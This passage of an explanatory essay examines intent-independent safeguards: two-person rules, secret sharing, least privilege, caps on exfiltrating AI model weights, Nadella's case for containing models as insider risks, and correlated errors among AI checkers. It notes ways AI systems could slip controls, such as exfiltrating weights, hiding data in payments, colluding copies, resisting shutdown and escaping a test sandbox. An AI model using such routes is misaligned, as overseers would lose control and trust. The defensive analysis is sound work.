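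Other clauses limit who can count as the second person. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling entry to the zone cannot form one with someone inside it. A two-person team must escort any visitor who lacks the right qualifications. The regulation permits departures from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

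In a no-lone zone, a technician with a wrench can damage a component without anyone's consent, so the partner has to notice and step in quickly. Engineers can remove that dependence for some acts, such as a launch, by requiring two people to carry them out, as with a safe that has two locks. A crew member can then prevent an unauthorised launch by doing nothing. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, which would launch only if the crew turned two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to work both. Lawlor describes a similar arrangement with two buttons ten feet apart.

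That difference may be why the official wording has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the rule as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorised act. The current regulation, which replaced it, aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Department of Defense manual defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance. I think the newer wording is more accurate, at least for maintenance, because a partner can react too late to stop an act.

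For some components, the U.S. Air Force uses what it calls split knowledge. It divides the information in a component so that no single person or two-person team can learn all of it. Two people who agreed to commit sabotage would still lack some of the information they needed.

### When more than two people hold the keys

If either of the bank's two officers falls ill, the builder does not get paid. The bank can avoid this by appointing more approvers than any payment needs. In k-of-n approval, n people have the power to approve and any k of them are enough. The ordinary two-person rule with two named officers is 2-of-2.

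If a scheme requires k of n people to approve an act, any k who collude can carry it out, and any n − k + 1 who are absent or unwilling can block it. In a 3-of-5 scheme for payments, any three colluders can send money to themselves, and any three absentees can block a legitimate payment. The table also shows how often a scheme would be unable to act if each person were unavailable on one day in ten, independently of the others.

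| Scheme | Colluders needed | Absentees who can block | Days on which the scheme is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |

Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 makes the payment far easier to complete, and a thief still needs one accomplice. But the thief can now choose between two colleagues, and three pairs could collude instead of one. A 3-of-5 scheme has ten possible trios. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, since a flu outbreak or a public holiday can make several approvers unavailable at once.

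When the protected item is a secret, such as a vault combination or a cryptographic key, a mathematical method can enforce a k-of-n rule exactly. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed it in 1979. In Pedersen's summary, it splits the secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

The method uses the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line and three to fix a parabola. For a 3-of-5 scheme, whoever sets it up chooses two random numbers, a and b, and forms the curve

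f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the secret. The five holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 17, a is 3 and b is 5. The five shares are then 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. The first three holders can recover the secret from their shares:

s = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

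Any other three holders would use different multipliers and get the same answer. Two holders learn nothing about the secret from their shares, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one curve of this form passes through it and their two points. Real systems use enormous primes so that nobody can try every possible secret on the vault. A cleverer pair with a faster computer would learn no more from their two shares, so this is one of the few constraints that do not weaken as the actor's ability grows.

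ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, uses secret sharing to protect a recovery key for the security system behind those names. Pedersen reports that ICANN gives trusted representatives of the internet community smartcards containing shares, and that at least five of them must take part to recover the key.

Secret sharing controls who can obtain a secret but not what they do with it. Once three bank officers have put a vault combination back together, each of them may know it and could return alone, so the bank would have to change the combination after every use. For the builder's $2 million, the bank would do better to collect three separate approvals, each valid only for that amount and that account.

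### Harm within ordinary access

When the rule works, no officer acting alone can send the $2 million, whatever that officer wants. With k-of-n approval, the same is true of any group of k − 1 people. This depends on the other approvers being honest, alert and free to refuse, and on there being no other way to move the money.

The claim covers only the acts on the bank's list. An officer who cannot send a large payment alone can still read a customer's balance and sell the information, or send a smaller payment that needs no second approval. An officer can also refuse to do something the bank badly needs done.

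A keyholder's refusal can be very damaging. Terry Childs was the only person with the keys to San Francisco's computer networks, which included payroll information and police records, and in 2008 he shut the city out of them for weeks. Pedersen recounts that Childs withheld the keys even after his arrest, but eventually gave them to the mayor. A 2-of-2 rule would not have solved this problem, because either keyholder could have kept the city out. A 2-of-3 rule might have solved it, because the other two keyholders could have restored access without Childs, provided that no administrator could change the keys alone.

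Lawlor uses Edward Snowden, a system administrator in US intelligence, to illustrate the insider threat. Snowden left the country with classified documents, and estimates of the number run from 50,000 to 1.7 million. A two-person rule for launching missiles doesn't stop an administrator from copying files. Lawlor concludes that everyone in an organisation must agree with its mission, but an employer can't verify agreement any more easily than loyalty. The employer could instead require two people to copy files in bulk.

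For routine work like opening customer records, it is more practical for the bank to limit which records a clerk can open than to require two people for each one. Under a two-person rule, a clerk who opens two hundred records a day would need a colleague alongside for the whole shift.

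## Limiting what one actor can do alone

Limited authority means giving an actor only the access and powers its task needs, and enforcing that limit from outside the actor. For example, a bank can set a clerk's account to show only the records of customers whose requests the clerk is handling. The limit holds even when no colleague is present, such as on a night shift.

Limits on each person's authority usually withstand collusion better than a two-person rule does. Two officers who conspire can defeat a two-person rule entirely, but two clerks who can each open 200 records a day can open only 400 between them. The exception is when two people can combine their powers to do something neither could do alone. For example, a clerk who can add suppliers and a clerk who can pay them could together invent a supplier and send it money.

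### Three principles of computer security

By 1975, when a large computer often had many users, computer scientists had worked out principles for keeping users out of each other's files. Three of these principles apply well beyond computers.

**Least privilege** is the computing name for limited authority, and it applies to programs as well as people. At an airline, a reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for passengers who give their names. A boarding agent needs the full passenger list, but only for flights at their own gate. If a detective asks the reservation agent who is on tomorrow's flight, the agent cannot print the list, so the request goes to a manager authorized to answer it. If a list leaks, investigators can start with the few people who could print it.

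Under **fail-safe defaults**, an actor starts with no access and gains specific permissions. This helps people find mistakes in the permissions sooner. Suppose a hospital opens a drug cabinet to a new pharmacist only after someone adds the pharmacist's name to that cabinet's list. If the hospital forgets a cabinet the pharmacist needs, the pharmacist will soon complain. If the hospital instead opens every cabinet by default and lists the forbidden ones, a cabinet it forgets to list may stay open for years, because people rarely complain about having too much access.

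**Separation of privilege** makes an act depend on two separate keys, so that one theft or lapse is not enough to allow it. The two-person rule is one example, but one person can also hold both keys. A cash machine requires a card and a PIN, so a thief who finds a wallet cannot withdraw money with the card alone.

A list of permissions can understate what an actor is able to do. Suppose a clerk cannot open the salary file but can edit the list of people who may. The clerk can add their own name to the list and then open the file. A clerk who cannot edit the list might still be able to reset the password of someone who can. Designers have to follow every such chain to its end, and "access" in an intent-independent claim has to include everything the actor could reach this way.

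### A cap that rests on arithmetic

The strength of some limits follows from simple division. An AI model's weights are the numbers that its developer sets during training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose the weights fill a 2-terabyte file, and the only link out of the computers that hold it carries at most 1 megabyte per second. The time needed to send the whole file is:

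size ÷ rate = 2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

If security staff examine the traffic every two days and cut off any transfer they find, a thief gets at most 173 gigabytes, less than 9% of the file. This limit is the same whether the thief is a spy, an engineer or the model itself.

The cap is practical because the data a company wants to send out is much smaller than the data it wants to keep in. If a written answer to a customer takes up 2,000 bytes, the link can still carry 500 answers a second. The cap would do little to protect a smaller secret. A thief could send 500 megabytes of engineering drawings over the link in just over eight minutes, and a password in a fraction of a second.

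The figure of 23 days also rests on assumptions that someone has to check. If the computers have ten such links, the time falls to 2.3 days. If a thief can shrink the file to a quarter of its size and still use it, the time falls to about six days, so the time does depend on the thief's ability. The cap does not stop a person from carrying out a disk. It also only delays the theft, which doesn't help if nobody looks at the traffic. To avoid relying on someone to look, the company could also cap the total, for example by closing the link after 200 gigabytes until two people agree to reopen it. That is enough for 100 million answers but only a tenth of the file.

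### How Anthropic restricts access to its weights

Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, describes these limits as "preliminary". It gives neither the permitted rate nor the size of a model, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out. The company expected to lower the rate over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. It added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on computers with no outside connection. Setting the limits had an early benefit, because the company's engineers had to find out what data was leaving and by what route.

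The same document describes a two-person rule for access to the weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The procedure does not require the second person to watch what the employee does with the access, so the employee may be working alone, with the limit on outgoing data as the remaining safeguard.

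Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these protections. Its definition covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This includes the people who use the two-person procedure. The controls must still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that the weights would be safe whatever its most trusted staff intended.

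### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

The attackers Anthropic listed were people and groups of people. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in a post titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era" that companies should plan for AI models themselves to act against them.

Nadella argues that engineers can usually trace an ordinary program's misbehaviour to particular code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights in the same way. Yet companies give models sensitive data and critical tasks. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes him as saying that models are a risk "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. His argument supports the premise that valid warning signs are lacking, without making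 any claim about how often models have harmful aims.

The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* reports that Nadella wrote, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start." He proposed seven principles, which NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists. The company should decide what the model can access and do, and the model should not be able to expand its own permissions. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. A separate model or mechanism should help to verify high-impact actions. The other three principles are continuous testing, independent audits and prompt disclosure of failures, which mostly help people find and repair weaknesses rather than limit what a model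 can do as it acts.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, to book its staff's travel. If the agent holds the company's credit card, the company depends on the agent's judgement. The company could instead give the card to a small separate program that pays for a ticket only if the passenger is on the staff list and the fare is below $1,000. The agent sends requests to that program and never sees the card number. A forged email might lead the agent to request a ticket for a stranger, but the program would not pay for it. Employees don't have to approve each booking, which helps because people tire of approving requests.

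The payment program should also keep the records, in a log that the agent cannot alter. If the agent writes its own log, an investigator has only the agent's account of what it did.

Nadella compares the power to stop a model to an emergency brake, and how much a brake protects depends on speed. The harm before a stop is at most:

acts per second × seconds until someone stops the agent × harm per act

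If an agent changes ten customer accounts a second and its supervisor takes two minutes to notice and react, it will have changed 1,200 accounts. Outside software that limits the agent to one change every ten seconds would reduce that to 12. Stopping an agent in time therefore requires a cap on its speed as well as a supervisor who notices the problem. Stopping can also do damage, for instance if the agent has paid half the staff and has not recorded which half. Companies have to divide such tasks into steps that they can safely interrupt.

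The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that the post states Nadella's own view, not Microsoft policy. The post names no specific technology or standard for containment. Microsoft sells models and the infrastructure to run them, so it stands to gain if customers decide they need more control systems. However, the argument does not depend on who makes it, and it closely follows what computer scientists recommended for human users half a century earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An ‘Insider Risk’* quotes Nadella's test that a trustworthy system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

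### Rules that a model learns and rules that bind it

A month earlier, Microsoft had published a different kind of safeguard, a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* reports that a model must accept correction, never resist shutdown and never go beyond what people have authorised. A model that can finish a task only by breaking these rules must fail the task. Microsoft accepts that this may make its models less useful. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*, the draft commits the company to safe and useful AI even if that means less "generality, autonomy, or capability". Microsoft asked for public comments and planned to use a revised version to guide training of its models for 2027 and beyond.

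Like Nadella's post, the code ranks human control above finishing the task, but it depends on the model's own behaviour. Training is meant to change what a model is inclined to do, which is the intention i in the formula for an intent-independent claim, H(i, a, k). That claim has to hold for the worst possible i. If the training fails, or somebody later tampers with the model, the learned rule may be missing when the company needs it. A permission held outside the model changes the model's access, a, and remains in force even if the training has failed.

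Companies can enforce some of the code's rules both ways.

| Rule | As training | As an outside limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | The model learns not to resist | Operators can cut off its computers and accounts through controls it cannot reach |
| Stay within the authorised task | The model learns not to take on more | Its account opens only what the task needs |
| Fail the task before breaking a rule | The model learns to give up | Separate software refuses the forbidden step |
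| Do not deceive people | The model learns to be honest | No full equivalent, though people can compare its statements with independent records |

Only the limits in the last column can support a claim that holds regardless of the model's intent. Training is still worth having because it can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and a well-trained model will test the outside limits less often. If trainers reward a model for every finished task, it can learn to get around rules to earn the reward. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that any violation of the code counts as a failure, which may correct this incentive by removing the reward, at least when trainers notice the violation.

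External limits can fail too. In July 2026, AI models got past the limits of an isolated test environment, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown’*. A company therefore has to show that a constraint is strong before relying on it.

Ordinary use shows that a control lets authorized users through, but it is poor evidence that the control keeps others out. Designers can make the enforcing part small enough to inspect line by line. The travel company's payment program could be a few hundred lines long, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way. Companies can also pay people to attack their systems, as Anthropic does. A more able model might succeed where those testers failed, so estimates of AI ability also matter.

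### How AI systems differ from employees

Many workplace rules rely on unwritten limits, such as how fast a person can work. A clerk who opens 200 records a day would need almost 14 years to copy a million of them, while software that opens five a second would need 2.3 days. A bank that gives an AI system a clerk's permissions has therefore given it far more power than the clerk had. The bank can restore the old protection by capping how many records the system can open each day, but it then gives up some of the speed it bought the system for.

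Limiting each actor gives less protection against large losses when the actors are copies of one AI model. Suppose a bank limits each of its 1,000 clerks to $5,000, and each clerk independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief. The expected loss is $5,000, and there is less than a 0.4% chance that five or more clerks are thieves. If the bank replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model has a harmful aim, the expected loss is still $5,000. But if the copies all behave alike, the bank will lose either nothing or $5 million. Real copies might not all behave alike, since they receive different instructions, but the bank has to assume that they could when it estimates its worst-case loss. It therefore needs a cap on what all the copies can pay out together.

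An employee usually has one job, and the employer can design permissions around it. A general-purpose agent may read email, write software and pay invoices on the same day. If it has the permissions for all three at once, it can combine them, for example by hiding the contents of a confidential email in a payment reference. The variety of tasks also makes it harder to list dangerous acts in advance. The Straits Times mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, which few companies would have thought to forbid. An agent that could send messages only to approved addresses could not contact the police unless someone had approved a police address.

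In some ways, AI systems are easier to constrain than people. A company can start a fresh copy for each task, give it only the access that task requires, and erase it afterwards. An employee would find it intolerable to get a new account for every task, and would still remember yesterday's documents. An employee can also leave with secrets on paper or in memory, whereas a model can act only through the computers and people it can reach. Its access is therefore easier to list, provided the list includes the people it might persuade.

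Punishment deters AI systems much less than it deters people. A model has no salary to lose, and nobody has established that it fears prison. Its owner could threaten to delete it, but a model that minds deletion would then have a reason to resist shutdown, the behaviour that Microsoft's code is meant to prevent. The people who deploy a model have money and reputations at stake, and they decide what it can access. Nadella argues that they remain responsible for what it does on their behalf, whatever assurances its developer has given them.

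## Whether two checks fail together

The fourth premise in the case for constraints is that the remaining safeguards will not fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as collusion, coercion or a shared blind spot, defeats several safeguards at once.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a bank officer has a 0.001 chance of approving a payment that should be stopped, whether from greed, fear or error. If two officers must approve it and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times lower than with one officer.

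Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and they often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a backup is worth. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables the others too. If p is the chance that one officer fails, then:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000, so the second officer cuts the risk only tenfold.

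| Share of failures that are common to both (β) | Chance that both fail | Reduction in risk from the second officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 500 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

Once β is much larger than p, the reduction is close to 1 ÷ β. A third officer exposed to the same common cause adds almost nothing, because the βp term does not change. The bank would do better to lower β, for example by choosing a second officer from another department with a different manager. Cutting β from 10% to 5% halves the risk.

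It is very hard to show that β is small. For rare failures, β is roughly the chance that the second officer fails given that the first one has, so estimating it takes many cases in which the first officer failed. An investigator who studied 3,000 such cases and found that the second officer had failed in none of them could be 95% confident that β was below 0.1%. No employer has 3,000 betrayals to study, so a claim that a second person cuts the risk a thousandfold has to rest on an argument about the causes of failure.

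### What records of conspiracies can tell

Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which conspiracies made up about 10% of the cases, which happens to match the β in the example. But in a more recent survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), nearly half of the 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers involved more than one perpetrator.

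| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Neither 10% nor 49% is an estimate of β, because the same β can produce nearly any figure in the records, depending on what controls the victims had. Suppose 100 officers at banks with a two-person rule are willing to steal, and ten of them have a colleague who is willing too. Only those ten can steal, so every theft in a database of completed thefts would be a conspiracy, even though β is 10%. At banks without the rule, all 100 could steal alone and few would look for a partner, so the database might show almost no conspiracies.

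ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on in the period, which also pushes the survey's figure up because larger frauds tend to have more perpetrators. The figure also includes accomplices who could not have served as the second approver, since about half were suppliers, customers or other outsiders. ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together, but a big fraud may simply need more people.

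Collusion is still common enough in these cases to plan for, and how often it occurs varies by region. It featured in 33% of the cases from the United States and Canada and 58% of those from Latin America and the Caribbean. A bank that used a β from another country could be badly wrong.

Nuclear security specialists have tended to discount the danger of insiders working together. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan describe, most experts considered a lone insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. But in the year that India's prime minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, two of her bodyguards conspired to assassinate her. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had recently joined the team. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium,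 potentially enough for a bomb.

The Gandhi case also shows why multiplying individual probabilities is risky. Each guard might have seemed very unlikely to turn on her in an ordinary year. But a single political event can change several people's loyalties at once, which makes the chance that two of them turn far higher than the product of their separate chances.

### Coercion and timing

A two-person rule can fail even when both people are honest, because both can be coerced. In the Northern Bank robbery of 2004, the robbers forced both of the officials needed to open the vault to help them. Bunn and Sagan write that the robbers had come to the officials' homes dressed as policemen. Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with taking part willingly and staging his family's kidnapping. A court acquitted him, but the bank's two-person rule would have failed either way.

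The Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983 combined collusion with coercion. A guard at the company's warehouse near Heathrow Airport was working with the robbers. He could not have opened the vault alone, but he helped them get in and reach the staff who could. The robbers doused those staff in petrol and threatened to set them alight unless they opened the vault, then left with about £26 million in gold.

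A gang that can take one family hostage can probably take two, so adding a second keyholder might double the gang's work, but it does not make success a thousand times less likely. For this kind of attack, β may be close to 1 if the gang knows who both keyholders are and can reach them on the same night. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes which found that coercion often works. A bank can make coercion harder by keeping the second keyholder's identity secret or by basing that person in another city. It can also fit a time lock, so that nobody in the building can open the vault at night, even under threat.

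Attackers can also wait until one safeguard is out of action. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff leaving the vault area had to walk through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, a neighbouring building processed medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American monitor. Every insider knew that the staff therefore turned it off on Thursdays and relied on the less sensitive Russian one.

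Suppose two monitors each miss one theft in 100. On most days their failures are independent, so together they miss one theft in 10,000, but on Thursdays they miss at least one in 100. Averaging over the week is reasonable for accidents, which are no more likely on Thursday than on any other day, but a thief who knows the schedule will always come on a Thursday. The beta-factor model was built for accidents. Anyone who applies it to betrayal should use the value of β at the worst moment, because an insider can choose that moment.

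### Partners who gain from the same lie

A second person can make dishonesty easier. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had pairs of volunteers roll dice in private. The first player reported a number to the second, who then rolled and reported too. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the volunteers reported matches far more often than that, and more often than people who made both rolls alone. Dishonest reporting fell when the researchers reduced or removed one player's incentive to lie.

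The stakes were small and neither player was responsible for checking the other, so the experiment is weak evidence about bank officers. It does suggest that a shared reward can lead a potential checker to join in the misconduct. A second approver whose bonus depends on the same deal is in a similar position to the second dice player.

### When more guards mean less security

After the September 11 attacks, US officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how backups can do damage and gave three ways in which extra guards could make a site less secure.

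**Common-mode error.** An extra engine helps an aircraft stay in the air if another engine stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the whole plane. Likewise, each new guard might help the attackers. If each guard independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is about 0.5% with five guards and 2% with twenty.

**Social shirking.** Guards who know that others are on duty may leave the work to them.

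**Overcompensation.** Managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, which uses up the extra safety.

Common-mode error applies differently to a second keyholder than to an extra guard. A vault that needs two keys is safe unless both keyholders become disloyal, whereas a guard with a weapon and a pass may be able to do serious harm alone. The effect of adding a person depends on whether a dangerous act now requires that person's consent or the person simply gains the power to commit one.

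Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan before the two men wrote their guide together. He accepted Sagan's warning and added that a site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, rush background checks on new ones and hold down pay. But he also argued that a larger force can have advantages that Sagan had left out. A small team may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. If three attackers face five guards and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty should make little difference. Guards who expect to lose may also run away, so reinforcements can make each of them more willing to fight.

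Bunn then showed how much Sagan's shirking example depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's version, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering each guard's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where n is the number of guards and e is each guard's chance.

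| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The third guard already makes the site slightly less secure under Sagan's assumption, while even the sixth helps a little under the mildest one. No published data show which column is most accurate. The formula also treats the guards as independent once it has set their individual chances, so even the 99% would be too high if one cause could disable them all. Bunn proposed collecting evidence from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage, with outside teams designing the tests. He acknowledged that guards know when an exercise is happening, which makes it a poor test of whether they shirk on an ordinary night.

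Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In an earlier conference version, a site has eight guards but needs ten, and its managers keep hiring until they believe it is secure. Without any of the three mechanisms, hiring closes the gap. With common-mode error included, security improves at first but falls before reaching the target, because the guard force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it and infiltrators get in. The managers respond by hiring even more guards, worsening the problem until the budget runs out.

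In the simulation, neither shirking nor overcompensation causes a collapse alone. Shirking wastes money and deepens the collapse that common-mode error causes. Overcompensation keeps the site close to the point where infiltration can start a collapse. Security recovers if the managers expand supervision along with the guard force.

These results come from assumptions, so they cannot show how often real sites go wrong. Ghaffarzadegan assumes that the likelihood of infiltration jumps tenfold as the guard force grows from 10% to 20% beyond what managers can supervise. A less steep increase might produce no collapse. Still, the simulation identifies a factor that sites can measure, namely whether supervision is keeping pace with hiring.

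### AI models that make the same mistakes

Companies often use one AI model to check another's work, which is useful only if the second model catches what the first gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

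Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One marker passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from a rival model, although the rival got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller model got 41%.

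Later research has confirmed that judge models favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that every model family it tested received more support from a judge in the same family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. A company that buys its worker and its checker from one developer should expect the checker to be somewhat lenient.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used a standard statistical formula to convert the overlap in their errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

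effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind can never raise the total above 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

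The correct answer to each question was the one most of 100 people gave, and people often disagree about such sentences. Some of the shared errors might therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Kohli tested this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed. He found that ambiguity explained less than a seventh of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy of 72% and the roughly 94% expected from independent judges.

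Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran similar tests with 32 judges and still got only about two effective votes. Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding them. In the most accurate panels of five or seven, they dropped one or two top judges whose votes were largely redundant and added lower-ranked models instead. The new panels were more diverse and slightly more accurate.

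The correlation φ is closely related to β. If two checkers each have the same small chance p of missing something, the chance that the second misses it when the first has is p + φ(1 − p), which is almost exactly φ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product descriptions, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those values, a second checker from the same family would cut the risk of a miss by a factor of 1.9, and one from a different family by 2.9. This assumes the correlation is the same for rare and serious failures as for everyday ones, which nobody has shown.

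Programmers have long known that separate teams make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

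Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the company or the programming language did not remove the problem. Every checker receives the same instructions, so an organisation that wants independent checks should look for the hard or ambiguous parts of the task.

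Backups still reduced failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where taking the majority answer from groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%.

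Majority voting is also a harsher test than most safeguards face. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Under a two-person rule, one objection is enough to stop an act, so a bad act gets through only if every checker is wrong, which happened here on 1.6% of the questions. That is still far more than the roughly three in 100 billion expected if the 15 models erred independently and each was wrong a fifth of the time. Letting any one of the 15 stop an act would also cause many false alarms, since the dissenting model is often mistaken.

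All of these studies measure unintentional mistakes, so they cannot show how often two models would share a harmful aim or cooperate in pursuing one. A safety claim that does not depend on intent has to allow for both. Using a checker from a different developer probably lowers both risks because the models were trained differently, but the overlap in errors between the most accurate models suggests that it will not remove them.

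### Allowing for a fixed number of traitors

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares the machines in a system to generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault-tolerant system keeps working correctly when some of its machines send false messages, even if nobody knows which ones. In the usual setting, where messages may arrive late, it needs at least 3f + 1 machines to withstand f faulty ones.

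To see why, suppose there are n machines, of which up to f are traitors. The system cannot wait for every vote, because the traitors might never send theirs, so it has to act once it has n − f votes. But the missing votes could belong to honest machines with slow connections, in which case all f traitors are among the votes that have arrived. That leaves n − 2f honest votes, which must outnumber the f dishonest ones:

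n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

A system therefore needs four machines to withstand one traitor, seven to withstand two and ten to withstand three. The guarantee is fully intent-independent as long as there are no more than f traitors. It holds whatever they do, even if they send different false messages to different machines.

Choosing f, the number of compromised machines the system can tolerate, requires a forecast of how many will be compromised. Suppose each machine independently has a 1% chance of falling under an attacker's control. With four machines, the chance that two or more do so is about 0.06%. With ten machines, the chance that four or more do so is about 0.0002%, roughly 300 times lower. Now add a 0.1% chance of a software flaw that gives the attacker every machine at once. The total risk is about 0.16% with four machines and 0.10% with ten, so the six extra machines now reduce it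 by only a little over a third.

The two-person rule contains the same kind of forecast, with f set at one, and a 3-of-5 scheme sets f at two. In each case, the designer must judge how many traitors there could be at the same time, but doesn't need to know who they will be. A design that withstands three traitors is enough for ten copies of one AI model if attackers tamper with the copies one by one. But if the model acquired a harmful aim in training, all ten copies may have it.

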